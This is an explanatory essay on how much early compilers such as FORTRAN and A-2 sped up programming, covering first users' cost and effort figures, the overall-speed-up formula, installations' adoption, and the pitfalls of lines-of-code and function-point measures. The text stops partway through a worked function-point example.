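# Did compilers and code generators speed up later software development? The historical evidence and what it implies for AI that writes code

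## What did compilers and code generators automate, and what counts as a speed-up?

Programming means writing the steps that solve a problem in a form a computer can follow. A processor responds only to its own numeric instructions, called machine code. Until the mid-1950s, people wrote almost all programs in machine code or in assembly language, a notation that names the same instructions one for one. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that programmers of the time saw their work as a creative art, and that experience had convinced them no machine could do it efficiently. Backus led the team that proved them wrong. Programmers have since handed parts of the job to compilers from the 1950s on, later to code generators and interactive tools, and in the 2020s to AI models that write code from a request in ordinary English.

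### One formula in three notations

The IBM 704, a scientific computer of the mid-1950s, had up to 32,768 numbered storage cells and did arithmetic in a working register called the accumulator. In FORTRAN, IBM's language for the machine, the single statement X = A + B adds two numbers, A and B, and stores the result as X. The same task takes three instructions in assembly language. The table puts A in cell 120, B in cell 121 and X in cell 122, the cells that *Training Manual on Programming for the IBM 704* (Tibery, 1960) uses to teach addition.

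| Assembly language | Effect | Machine code: operation | Machine code: address |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA A | Clears the accumulator and copies A into it | 000101000000 | 000000001111000 |
| FAD B | Adds B | 000011000000 | 000000001111001 |
| STO X | Copies the sum into X | 000110000001 | 000000001111010 |

Each instruction fills a 36-bit word. The first twelve bits hold the operation code, the last fifteen hold the address, and the nine in between are zeros here. Tibery's beginners write ADD where the table has FAD because they are adding whole numbers. FORTRAN treats A and B as floating-point numbers (a fraction with an exponent), so the compiler produces FAD, according to the rules set down by Sheridan, who wrote part of the compiler.

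An assembler is a program that turns the left-hand column of the table into the two on the right. It looks up the operation codes and decides which cells A, B and X will occupy. IBM's *FORTRAN I, II, and 709* (1959) explains that when programmers choose cells by hand, an instruction that names cell 0700 goes wrong as soon as the data moves, and the programmer may then have to change every other numbered address in the program too.

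A compiler takes the statement X = A + B itself as input. *FORTRAN Assembly Program (FAP) for the IBM 709/7090* (Moore, 1961) distinguishes assemblers from compilers by their input language. An assembler accepts something close to the computer's own language, whereas a compiler accepts something like the technical language in which people state problems. FORTRAN is therefore a high-level language, in which one statement stands for several machine instructions. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) looked at early programs and found averages from about 4 to about 20 instructions per statement, depending on the program.

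Some formulas call for operations that the 704 did not have. One root of a quadratic equation, as IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957) writes it, is

ROOT = (-B + SQRTF(B**2. - 4.*A*C)) / (2.*A)

where ** means "to the power of" and SQRTF is the square root. The compiler did not work out how to take a square root. It drew on a library, a stock of finished routines that any program can call. Somebody had to write each routine once. Tibery reprints the description of a square-root routine by R. Johnson of Lockheed Aircraft, dated November 1955, which runs four rounds of Newton's method. It circulated through SHARE, an association of 704 users who exchanged routines to avoid writing the same thing twice. So a library saves work by reuse and a compiler saves it by translation, and a single FORTRAN statement could benefit from both.

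A code generator is a program that writes source code or machine code from a shorter specification. Compilers fit that description. *Evolution of Compilers* (Jensen, 1966) describes them as generating the symbolic instructions from the programmer's broader statements. But programmers usually reserve the name for tools whose input describes a result, such as the layout of a printed report, and leaves out the steps. IBM's primer says that a programmer cannot give the 704 the equation 3x² + 1.7x − 31.92 = 0 and direct it to find the roots; the programmer has to supply the formula above. A program that accepted the equation alone and wrote the ROOT statement would be a code generator in this narrower sense.

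The meaning of "programming" has changed as the tools have changed. According to Backus, many people in 1954 used "automatic programming" to mean only mnemonic operation codes and symbolic addresses, which is roughly what an assembler provides. Few people today would call an assembler automatic programming. A claim that a tool automates half of programming therefore refers to half of the work that people still did themselves at the time.

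### Which stages a compiler touches

Software work starts with deciding what to build and continues through design, coding, debugging (finding and removing errors), testing (checking that the program does what it should) and maintenance (changing the program once it is in use). The stages overlap, and people go back and forth between them.

The FORTRAN compiler automated coding and also some planning that had little to do with the problem being solved. Programmers in the 1950s had to plan details such as where to store each number and how to allocate the IBM 704's three index registers, which step through lists of data. The compiler took over that work. IBM gives an example of a five-line FORTRAN program that repeats a short calculation ten times, and says the assembly-language equivalent would take several dozen instructions. A compiler still leaves the programmer to decide what to build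 and which method to use. To solve a quadratic equation, for example, the programmer has to know the quadratic formula or look it up.

Compilers remove part of the work of debugging. The compiler lists statements that break the rules of the language, and programmers who no longer assign cells by hand cannot assign them wrongly. Errors in reasoning remain, because the compiler translates any valid statement, even one that doesn't do what the programmer intended. In one job that Backus and colleagues describe, the program compiled and ran but gave wrong results, and the programmer traced the fault to one of his own FORTRAN statements. People also still do most of the testing. Tibery, for example, has trainees check the machine's answers by hand computation. Maintenance becomes somewhat easier, because rewriting one statement and recompiling is easier than searching through instructions, but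 somebody still has to work out what to change and what the change might break.

The affected stages made up most of the total, by Backus's estimates. Backus and colleagues put preparing a problem at about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer, and planning, writing and debugging at more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. Backus later gave a similar cost estimate for computer centres in 1954. Programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. If programmers and the machine cost the same, one dollar in every two went on programmers and another 25 to 50 cents on debugging runs, or 63 to 75 per cent of the total.

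These are round figures from people who wanted to build a compiler and had to justify it. They cover running scientific problems on expensive machines, leave out maintenance, and combine planning with coding, so they don't show what coding alone cost. They still make it plausible that a compiler could affect most of the work in 1954.

### What "faster" can mean

If a compiler lets a programmer write in one hour what used to take ten, that task is ten times faster. How much cheaper the whole project becomes depends on how much of the budget went on that task. Moore's remark that programming with a compiler is faster applies to the task, not to the price of a finished system.

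The total amount of software people produce can change at yet another rate, because it depends on how many people write programs and what they choose to write once programs cost less. Backus and colleagues mention courses of one to three days that taught FORTRAN to people who had never programmed. Ten slow newcomers may add more software than one expert who has doubled in speed, so the number of programs could rise sharply even if no individual programmer had sped up.

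The strongest claim is that a tool raises the rate of improvement, so that productivity grows by a larger percentage each year than it did before the tool arrived. Tenfold faster tasks, cheaper projects and more software do not establish this, because they are all consistent with productivity that jumps once and then grows at its old rate.

### From a faster task to a faster job

Simple arithmetic connects the speed of a task to the speed of the whole job. Let the job originally take one unit of time. Call the automated share f: the fraction of the original work that the tool affects. Call the task speed-up s: how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the work still takes 1 − f. The automated part used to take f and now takes f/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

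S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work becomes ten times faster, the new time is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and S is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If that half becomes a thousand times faster, S is still just under 2. The other half takes as long as before, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − f), which here is 2.

The reasoning comes from computer design. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued that the part of a calculation that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Engineers now call this limit Amdahl's law. It also applies to software projects, because they have parts that a given tool does not affect.

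With figures from the 1950s, the formula gives an overall speed-up, S, that is smaller than the speed-up of the automated tasks, s. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that FORTRAN brought a four-to-one saving in programming and debugging, so s is 4. If those tasks made up two-thirds of the cost of solving a problem, S is 2 and the total cost halves. If the same ratio held for elapsed time, where their share was 90 per cent, S would be about 3.1. The speed-up from the same tool can therefore be four, about three or two, depending on whether one measures the automated tasks alone, total elapsed time or total cost.

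The formula assumes that the stages a tool doesn't automate take as long as before, but they may not. A compiler that catches an error early also saves time in testing, and a generator whose output nobody can read may lengthen maintenance.

The formula also assumes that the job stays the same size, but people often respond to a better tool by taking on bigger jobs. If a team still spends half its week on coding but codes ten times as fast, it does 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 old weeks' worth of work in a week. That figure is fair only if the additional code is worth as much as the old code and needs no additional design or testing, which seems unlikely. The fixed-size formula is safer for estimating the cost of a given piece of software.

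### One-time gains and compounding

In the earlier example, coding was half the work, and the first tool cut it to 0.05 of the job's original time. If a second tool makes coding ten times faster again, the total time drops from 0.55 to 0.505, and S rises from 1.82 to 1.98. The second tool speeds up coding by the same factor as the first, but it speeds up the whole job by only 9 per cent because little coding time remained to save. To match the first tool's effect on the whole job, a new tool would have to speed up work other than coding.

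This is one reason to keep apart two patterns that look alike at the start. A one-time gain raises the level of output once and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. Compounding is a process in which each improvement makes further improvements come faster or cost less. Suppose that without new tools a team's output would stand still at 1. Over seven periods a one-time gain might run

1, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10

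and a compounding process might run

1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6, 11.4.

Someone comparing the two teams in the second period would think the tenfold tool was revolutionary and might not notice the other team's improvement. By the seventh period the compounding team is ahead, and the gap keeps widening. Its series grows this way because each addition is one and a half times the one before (0.5, then 0.75, then about 1.1). If that ratio, the feedback factor k, were below 1, the additions would shrink and the series would level off.

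Measuring once before and once after a tool arrives cannot distinguish the two patterns. Even a long run of gains may not be enough. If unrelated inventions each doubled output, one per decade, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8 and look like compounding, although no invention had helped produce the next. Evidence for compounding has to show that earlier inventions helped produce later ones. Backus and colleagues spent two and a half years and 18 man-years on the FORTRAN system. If its gains compounded, later compilers should have taken less time or less work to build because their makers used FORTRAN or a descendant of it.

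## How much did the first compilers speed up programming?

Backus estimated that programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of running a computer centre in 1954, and the share was bound to grow as machines got cheaper. Grace Hopper, who directed programming research for the makers of the UNIVAC computer, described the same problem in terms of speed. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that the Mark I, the wartime Navy computer on which she started, did three additions a second, while the UNIVAC I did 3,000. Programmers had not become a thousand times faster, so the machine ran programs much faster than people could write them.

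Programmers reused each other's routines by copying them by hand, and they had to add a constant to every address in the copy because the routine now started at a different line. They made mistakes in the addition and misread characters, turning a 4 into an A or a B into 13. Between October 1951 and May 1952, Hopper wrote A-0, a compiler that did the copying and adding for them. Its successor, A-2, worked the same way. The programmer listed the operations and, for each one, gave the code word of a library routine and the locations of its inputs and results. The compiler fetched the routines from tape, adjusted their addresses and joined them into one program.

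The programmer still had to break formulas into separate operations. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952), for example, splits y = e^(−x²) sin cx into five: square x, raise e to the negative of that number, multiply c by x, take the sine, and multiply the two results together. FORTRAN's compiler later did this automatically.

Hopper claimed in 1952 that a well-stocked library would cut programming from weeks to hours. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) reported that the A-2 compiler took three to eighteen minutes of computer time to produce a finished program. She also said that coding and debugging took only 15 per cent of the time needed to prepare a problem, with problem definition, analysis and programming taking the other 85. If A-2 had eliminated coding and debugging entirely, preparation would have been about 1.18 times as fast (1/0.85).

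That is hard to reconcile with Backus and colleagues, who put planning, writing and debugging at more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. Part of the difference may come from how Hopper defined her terms. She used "programming" to mean fitting a problem to a particular machine and drawing detailed flow charts, and "coding" to mean turning the charts into instructions. FORTRAN took over the coding and also some of the machine-specific planning that Hopper counted in her 85 per cent, so it could save more time than coding alone took.

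### Why most programmers expected compilers to fail

The early systems saved people time but used more computer time. According to Backus, they slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, mostly because the machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic and the systems spent their time in subroutines that did it instead. Hopper conceded that A-2, which did all its arithmetic in floating decimal, sometimes wasted computer time.

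A slowdown of that size could cancel the saving. At the highest programming share in Backus's 1954 figures, a centre would spend $75 of every $100 on programming and debugging and $25 on running finished programs. A system that made the machine five times slower would raise the $25 to $125, so the centre would spend more than before even if programming became free.

The trade-off is different for a program that runs only once. Hopper designed A-0 to get answers quickly from such programs. So whether a compiler was worth using depended on what an installation did with its machine. *A comparison of 650 programming methods*, an evaluation of two compilers for another IBM computer, the 650, likewise offers no universal answer, because the costs of machine time and programmer time differ from place to place, as do the programmers' skills and the problems they work on.

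Experience with slow systems led people to believe that nobody could automate efficient programming. Hopper's superiors and peers told her that computers could only do arithmetic, not write programs. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus described a "priesthood" of programmers who welcomed small aids for their clerical work but resented and mocked plans to open programming to outsiders. His main example is a compiler that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. It was, by Backus's account, the first compiler to accept ordinary algebraic formulas, but the profession ignored it for years. It also made programs run about ten times slower, partly because MIT's Whirlwind computer had only 1,024 storage cells when the work began.

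The sceptics had also heard a lot of overselling. Some promoters claimed that their systems had almost human understanding, but buyers found clumsy programs full of exceptions. FORTRAN's designers oversold their system too. In their preliminary report of November 1954, they wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". When they visited customers that winter, they said the compiler would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving that estimate for the next two years. They also promised that compiled programs would run fast. Most of their listeners did not believe this, and the designers later admitted that they had based the promise more on faith than on knowledge.

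### How FORTRAN's compiler wrote fast programs

The IBM 704 made the task harder because it did floating-point arithmetic in its own circuits, about ten times faster than before. Suppose that a program takes 100 seconds on an older machine, with 90 spent on floating-point subroutines and 10 on looping and working out addresses. An inefficient compiler that doubles the 10 seconds makes the run only 10 per cent longer. On the 704, the floating-point arithmetic takes 9 seconds instead of 90, so the same compiler lengthens the run from 19 seconds to 29, or by about 50 per cent.

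Backus's team believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. The 1954 costs support this belief. If programming and debugging become four times cheaper and finished programs run as fast as hand-written ones, the centre's 100 dollars fall to about 44. If they run at half that speed, the 100 dollars fall only to about 69, before counting the slower test runs. Because of this concern, the team treated language design as the easy part and put most of its effort into optimisation, which means rearranging a program to run faster without changing its results.

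Some of the optimisation was simple. When a formula contained B/2 twice, the compiled program worked it out once and reused the answer. To square a number, it multiplied the number by itself instead of using the slower general routine for powers.

The compiler had to do much more analysis to handle tables of numbers. Suppose a table has 20 rows and 20 columns, and the machine stores it one column after another. A program can find the entry in row I and column J by multiplying J by 20 and adding I, but this takes a multiplication for every lookup. A programmer working by hand would notice that the next entry along a row is always 20 cells away and would add 20 instead. The compiler could do the same whenever a DO statement, which repeats a block of statements while stepping a counter, controlled the row or column number. To find those cases, it had to examine the whole program's structure.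 It also moved calculations out of loops where it could, so the machine did them once instead of on every repetition.

Another problem was that the 704 had only three index registers, and a program that steps through many tables needs more. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote their section of the compiler as if the machine had an unlimited number. Lois Haibt's section then simulated the program, with random choices at the branches, to estimate how often each part would run. Sheldon Best's section used those estimates to assign the three real registers so that the program seldom had to move their contents to and from storage.

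The compiler's output surprised even its developers, who sometimes took a radically rearranged program for a mistake until they studied it and found it was correct. By Backus's account, no other compiler optimised as well until the middle or late 1960s. Backus (1978), in *Transcript of Presentation*, also recalled his annoyance at Alan Perlis, who liked to point out that a graduate student had written a version of Perlis's IT compiler, which did not try to optimise, in a single summer.

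Users found that FORTRAN programs were about as fast and about as long as hand-coded ones. This removed the main objection to the earlier systems, but left open how much work FORTRAN saved.

### What the first users reported

The figures come from four sources. Backus and colleagues described one job in their 1957 paper. *Present Status of FORTRAN*, a September 1957 memo from Programming Research, Backus's department at IBM, reported customers' estimates. In 1958, Backus published a comparison of costs at a contract programming firm. Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories when FORTRAN arrived, gave the findings of studies there in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*.

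| Source | Comparison | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Backus and colleagues | Time to code one job, against the programmer's guess for hand coding | 4 hours against 3 days |
| Programming Research | Customers' estimates of the time and money that programming took | 2 to 10 times less |
| Backus | Average cost per debugged instruction, FORTRAN jobs against assembly-language jobs | About 4 times less |
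| Ryckman, effort | Programming and coding effort, leaving out problem formulation and analysis | 5 to 10 times less |
| Ryckman, cost | People and machine costs of programming, compiling and debugging | 2.5 times less |

The single job is the weakest evidence. A programmer who had taken a one-day FORTRAN course wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days, he coded six times faster with FORTRAN, but only twice as fast if the day spent on the course is included. FORTRAN may also have suited this job unusually well, since each statement produced about 21 instructions, while the average Backus gave a year later, leaving out library routines, was seven. Backus and colleagues warned that one case is seldom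 a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's authors pick the case.

The memo draws on many more installations but contains only estimates, which IBM's local representatives collected less than five months after the compiler's release. It also does not separate time from money. The range from two to ten may reflect real differences between installations, or different ideas of what counted as programming.

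Backus's fourfold figure comes from the records of the Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of programming under contract. He wrote that most 704 installations could not give accurate programming costs, but this firm had logged programming time and the machine time used for debugging, for many jobs in assembly language and many others in FORTRAN. Dividing by the number of machine instructions is reasonable here because the two methods produced programs of about the same length. However, the jobs themselves were different. If the firm kept its hardest work in assembly language, part of the fourfold gap is due to the work rather than the compiler. Backus did not report how many jobs there were or how much they varied. He added that the elapsed time for programming had often fallen by ten to one, so customers may have seen a bigger drop in waiting time than the firm saw in costs.

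General Motors was a customer with no compiler to sell, and its cost figure covers what Ryckman called a large set of programs. The effort figure also agrees with a rough cross-check. If programmers finish the same number of statements a day in any language (the constant-lines rule), seven instructions per statement would make coding seven times faster, which is within General Motors' range. But the laboratory was a willing early user that had suggested additions to the language, and its staff had trained and written programs before the compiler arrived. Ryckman presented the results two decades later and did not explain how the studies had matched FORTRAN programs with assembly-language ones.

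Most of these weaknesses would make FORTRAN look better than it was, but one would make it look worse, because in 1957 everybody was new to FORTRAN while some had years of practice in assembly language. Together, the figures make it likely that the cost of producing a working program fell by a factor of two to four, and that the coding itself sped up by more. The figures are too rough to support a narrower estimate.

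### Why cost fell less than coding effort

General Motors reported both a task speed-up and a cost saving, so its numbers fit the formula for overall speed-up, S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). Here S is 2.5 and s lies between 5 and 10. Solving for the automated share gives

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s).

If s = 5, then f = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and if s = 10, then f = 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. On this reading, FORTRAN affected between two thirds and three quarters of the cost, and even a compiler that made coding instantaneous could not have cut the total cost by more than a factor of three or four.

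The result falls in much the same range as Backus's own cost estimates, but it doesn't confirm them. Backus's totals include the cost of running finished programs, while General Motors' figure covers only the cost of producing them.

The formula also applies only if s and S describe parts of the same whole, and here they don't. The effort figure counts people's work, excluding problem analysis, while the cost figure adds machine time, which a compiler can increase or reduce. If people accounted for 80 dollars of every 100 spent under assembly language, and FORTRAN cut that to 10 dollars while compiling raised the machine's share from 20 dollars to 30, the total would be 40 dollars, a saving of 2.5 to 1. The total would also be 40 dollars if people's work fell from 60 dollars to 10 and quicker debugging cut machine time from 40 dollars to 30. Both cases fit what Ryckman reported, although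 people's original share of the cost was 80 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other. The two-thirds to three-quarters range therefore only illustrates how a five- to tenfold gain in one part can shrink to 2.5 overall.

Machine time probably explains a good part of the shrinkage. The compiler translated about 100 instructions a minute. At seven instructions per statement, a program of 400 statements tied up the whole 704 for 28 minutes, and correcting one statement meant compiling all of it again. Ryckman said the cost of compiling, testing and recompiling usually became prohibitive above 300 to 400 statements. The 704 also tended to break down before a large program had finished. The early error messages led to more attempts. A missing parenthesis, for example, produced "nonzero level reduction", which new users could not understand.

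IBM eased the problem in the spring of 1958 with FORTRAN II, which let programmers split a program into pieces and recompile only the piece they had changed. General Motors then used FORTRAN for nearly all its application programming. Ryckman did not say whether the 2.5-to-1 figure dates from before or after that change.

The 2.5 figure also doesn't measure the saving on a whole project. Suppose that producing a program by hand cost 100 dollars and analysing the problem cost another 50, which FORTRAN did not reduce. The total would then fall from 150 dollars to 90, a saving of only about 1.7 to 1. Including the cost of running finished programs similarly reduces Backus's fourfold figure to about two.

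### How quickly installations switched

Customers' actual use of the compiler is in some ways better evidence than their estimates. IBM released the compiler to all 704 installations in April 1957. By the start of September, its representatives had reported on 35 of them. Nine could not use FORTRAN because their machines lacked magnetic drums, and three had special problems that IBM had not designed it for. Of the other 23, 70 per cent were preparing at least a fifth of their programs in FORTRAN, and 35 per cent at least half. The heaviest user listed was Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which used FORTRAN for 75 per cent of its new problems. The memo also forecast that FORTRAN would handle more than half of all scientific problems on the 704 within six months.

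The forecast held up fairly well. In April 1958 IBM surveyed 26 installations, and more than half of them used FORTRAN for over half their problems. Many used it for 80 per cent or more. By the autumn about 60 installations, with 66 machines, could run FORTRAN, and according to reports at the time it was producing more than half of their new machine instructions.

FORTRAN's share of new programs could be larger than its share of computer time, because the programs that customers chose not to write in FORTRAN in 1957 were most often a few very large and complicated ones, such as nuclear reactor calculations, which used most of the available running time. General Motors measured the load on its computer and found that FORTRAN accounted for 40 per cent of it by the end of 1957, eight months after FORTRAN arrived.

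The customers who adopted FORTRAN had disbelieved Backus's talks, and they paid for the retraining themselves. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus (1978) said that such a sceptical profession took up FORTRAN so fast mainly for economic reasons. Installations would hardly have moved half their work within about a year if the saving had been trivial or if compiled programs had run at a fifth of the speed of hand-coded ones. Their adoption of FORTRAN does not show whether the saving was twofold or fourfold, since either would have been reason enough to switch.

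All of this evidence comes from scientific and engineering work, and there were reasons to expect a smaller speedup in business programming. In 1958 Backus thought that languages for commercial data processing were still too rigid, and that fast output mattered more there and was harder to achieve. Hopper had pointed out another difficulty in 1955. The sine of x is the same everywhere, so one library routine serves every user, but "gross pay" would probably need a different routine at every company. We therefore can't assume that FORTRAN's ratios apply to Hopper's business language, FLOW-MATIC, or to COBOL, which used FLOW-MATIC as one of its main sources.

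### New programmers and larger programs

General Motors hoped FORTRAN would help its 15 to 20 full-time programmers get more done. It also expected that engineers and scientists in other departments could learn to write their own programs instead of waiting for a specialist, which Ryckman called the more important expectation. IBM had aimed for this too, and in *The FORTRAN System*, Goldberg, Herrick and colleagues promised that programming would require considerably less training.

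Ryckman said that a large part of the early FORTRAN work at General Motors was programs converted from assembly language, but that a more significant part came from outside groups. A ratio of old to new programming time does not measure these groups' contribution, because an engineer who could not program in 1956 has no earlier time to compare with, however much useful work FORTRAN let that engineer do in 1957.

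Ryckman estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only the specialists had been programming, in assembly language. A one-time gain in productivity would be enough to triple the growth rate, without any compounding. If people start writing three times as many programs a month and keep running the old ones, the workload grows three times as fast from then on, even if nobody's productivity improves again.

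Ryckman remarked that the measured savings soon lost much of their meaning, because people used FORTRAN to write larger and more complex programs and direct comparison with the old method was no longer possible. In 1958, Backus gave the early example of a program to prove geometry theorems, which Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester were working on at IBM. It would come to about 16,000 machine instructions, compiled from 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements. Some of the people behind programs like this one felt that writing them would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to manage the details of machine code. If they were right, the task speed-up for such programs cannot be measured, because there could have been no hand-coded version to time against the FORTRAN one.

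## How is programming speed measured, and how do the measures mislead?

FORTRAN's first users reported twofold to tenfold savings, measured in days, dollars or cost per instruction. Some of that range comes from the different units. Productivity is output divided by effort, and both are hard to measure for software.

Productivity figures also depend on how effort is counted. A draft guideline that Allan Albrecht wrote at IBM in 1983, which SHARE, the IBM users' association, printed with a session report, defines a work-year in two ways. One definition assumes about 2,087 hours of work. The other excludes holidays, training and other absences, leaving about 1,565. The same team looks a third more productive per work-year under the first definition. Jones (2014) complained in *The Mess of Software Metrics* that many published figures omit more than half of the true effort, most often unpaid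 overtime, management and the work of part-time specialists such as technical writers.

### Lines of code and the constant-lines rule

Lines of code are the oldest unit of output and the easiest to count, but people disagree about what counts as a line. Spooner (1982), in *A Study of Quantitative Measurements of Programmer Productivity*, reviewed productivity measures for a US Navy software office. He cited research in which counts of the same program differed by more than two to one, and listed points of disagreement such as whether to count comments, data declarations and code written only for testing. Programmers can also pad the count. One company counted every line regardless of length, then found that its programmers were spreading single statements over several lines. Spooner warned that such a measure might even lead programmers to resist high-level languages, because the same task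 takes more lines in a lower-level language.

Under the constant-lines rule, programmers finish about as many statements per day in any language. If the rule is true, researchers can measure the speed-up from one language to another without timing programmers. They can write the same program in both languages and count the statements, and the ratio of the counts is the speed-up.

The rule rests on a few reports from around 1970. One came from Fernando Corbató, who led MIT's development of Multics, an operating system written largely in PL/I, a high-level language. The U.S. Air Force's *Proceedings of PL/I Seminars, December 5, 1967 and March 5, 1968* (1968) reports that he told the March seminar that programmers produced about as many debugged lines per day in assembly language as in a compiler language. He was describing his team's experience and gave no counts.

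In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) compared Corbató's average for Multics with two large projects in assembly language. One was OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed, and the other was a telephone switching system at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

| Project | Language | Debugged output per man-year |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, control programs | Assembly | About 600 words |
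| Bell, language translators | Assembly | About 2,200 words |
| OS/360, control programs | Assembly | 600 to 800 instructions |
| OS/360, language translators | Assembly | 2,000 to 3,000 instructions |
| Multics, both kinds | PL/I | 1,200 statements |

The Multics figure falls between the rates for the two kinds of program, although each PL/I statement does more than an assembly instruction. Brooks thought a constant rate was reasonable because every statement takes some thought and may introduce an error. In his notes, he added that W. M. Taliaffero had reported a constant 2,400 statements a year in assembly language, FORTRAN and COBOL, and that E. A. Nelson of the System Development Corporation had found a threefold productivity gain for high-level languages. Nelson's standard deviations were wide, so the average is a poor guide to what any one project would gain.

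### From 1,200 statements to a fivefold gain

Brooks estimated that each PL/I statement in Multics corresponded to three to five words of handwritten code, so the 1,200 statements a programmer produced in a year were equivalent to 3,600 to 6,000 words. If an assembly-language programmer doing the same mixture of work would have finished about 1,200 words in that time, PL/I made programming three to five times faster. Brooks concluded that a suitable high-level language might raise productivity by "as much as five times".

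Brooks's estimate of the gain depends on the mix of easy and hard programs in Multics. If Multics was as hard to write as Bell's control programs, which programmers wrote at 600 words a year, the gain would be between 6 and 10. If it was as easy as Bell's translators, at 2,200 words a year, the gain would be only 1.6 to 2.7. Brooks took a figure in the middle but gave no breakdown of the Multics work to support it. Within assembly language alone, output varied nearly fourfold with the kind of program, about as much as the effect he was trying to measure.

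The three-to-five ratio holds up better. Corbató said that his compiler produced about ten instructions per statement, but that the best compiled code was two to three times worse than handwritten code in speed, and roughly in size. Dividing ten by two or three reduces the apparent tenfold gain to between 3.3 and 5, close to Brooks's range. FORTRAN needs little such correction because its compiled programs were about as long as handwritten ones.

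Brooks also had to assume that the projects were alike in everything but language. The Multics team developed its system on CTSS, an earlier MIT system that let many people use one computer at the same time from their own terminals. If that helped them, the benefit is counted as PL/I's in Brooks's comparison. He thought the man-years covered similar activities, but admitted nobody could tell how much planning Bell had included in its figure.

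Another part of Corbató's talk shows that line counts don't capture the value of redesigning a program. His team reworked the program that managed a high-speed storage drum and cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000 in less than a month, though they hadn't finished testing it. Measured by net code added, their output was negative 40,000 words. Corbató regarded this ability to redesign quickly as one of the main benefits of using a compiler.

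### Why later data have not settled the rule

A proper test would have several teams write the same program in different languages. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) points out that doing this with experienced programmers costs too much, so language designers rely on intuition or line counts instead.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, offer far larger samples. Delorey, Knutson and Giraud-Carrier (2007), in *Programming Language Trends in Open Source Development*, used the change records of 9,997 projects on the hosting site SourceForge to see which languages people used between 2000 and 2005. Such records show who changed which lines and when, but not how many hours the work took. A contributor who adds 1,000 lines in a year may have worked every day or on two weekends, so lines per person per year depend on how much time people spend as well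 as how fast they work.

*Average lines added/deleted by commits across languages* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, analysed 3.2 million commits from 585 projects. A commit is a set of changes a programmer saves together. After allowing for project size and leaving out commits of 10,000 lines or more, the average commit in Ruby added 0.7 times as many lines as one in C, and the average commit in Objective-C added twice as many. Including the larger commits lowered Java's figure from 1.5 times C's to 0.9, which shows how easily a few extreme cases can change a ranking of languages. Language and project size together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. These results bear only loosely on the constant-lines rule, because a commit doesn't correspond to a day's work or a fixed amount of functionality.

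### Half the lines, twice the features

Even if programmers write the same number of lines per day of coding in any language, lines per day over a whole project can fall when the project finishes sooner. Suppose a feature takes 1,200 lines in assembly language or 300 in a high-level language, programmers write 30 lines per day of coding in either, and design and testing take 20 days regardless. The project takes 60 days in assembly language and 30 in the high-level language, but average output is 20 lines per day in assembly language and only 10 in the high-level language.

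| | Assembly language | High-level language |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 days | 10 days |
| Design and testing | 20 days | 20 days |
| Total for one feature | 60 days | 30 days |
| Lines per day, whole job | 20 | 10 |
| Features in 60 days | 1 | 2 |

The team has doubled what it delivers, but a manager who tracks lines per day would report that productivity had halved. Jones compares design to a factory's fixed costs. When a factory makes fewer units, each unit carries a larger share of those costs. Similarly, a high-level language reduces the number of lines, so each line accounts for a larger share of the design work. With f at two thirds and s at four, the formula for overall speed-up gives the same doubling: 1/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2.

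The rule is also ambiguous. In this example, it holds for days spent coding but not for total days of work. Brooks and Taliaffero gave rates per year, and the assembly-language rates that Brooks used include testing. If the rule holds over whole years, design and testing shrink too, and a language that needs a quarter of the statements makes the entire job four times faster rather than twice as fast. Brooks did not break down the Multics or Taliaffero figures by activity, so we can't tell from them which version is right. The version for coding days is the safer assumption because it doesn't require a compiler to speed up work it isn't used for.

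### Function points

Albrecht wanted a unit of output that would stay the same when the programming language changed. In his guideline, he called for a measure that would leave a programming department free to choose new technologies, and he gave high-level languages and code generators as examples. He proposed the function point, which measures what a program does for its user. COSMIC's *The idea of Allan Albrecht* traces a family of methods to his 1979 conference paper, several of which are now separate international standards. Jones warns that these methods give different counts for the same software.

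To count function points, one lists five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, inquiries (questions that the program answers at once without changing its data), files that the program maintains, and files that it shares with other programs. Each item is simple, average or complex, depending mainly on how many pieces of data and how many files it involves, and each grade has a fixed weight. A small program for a club's members and their payments might come out like this:

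| Item | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Form to add a member: 10 pieces of data, one file | Simple input | 3 |
| Form to record a payment: 4 pieces of data, two files | Simple input | 3 |
| Monthly report: 8 pieces of data, two files | Average output | 5 |
| Lookup of one member | Simple inquiry | 3 |
| Member file and payment file | Two simple internal files | 14 |
| Total before adjustment | | 28 |

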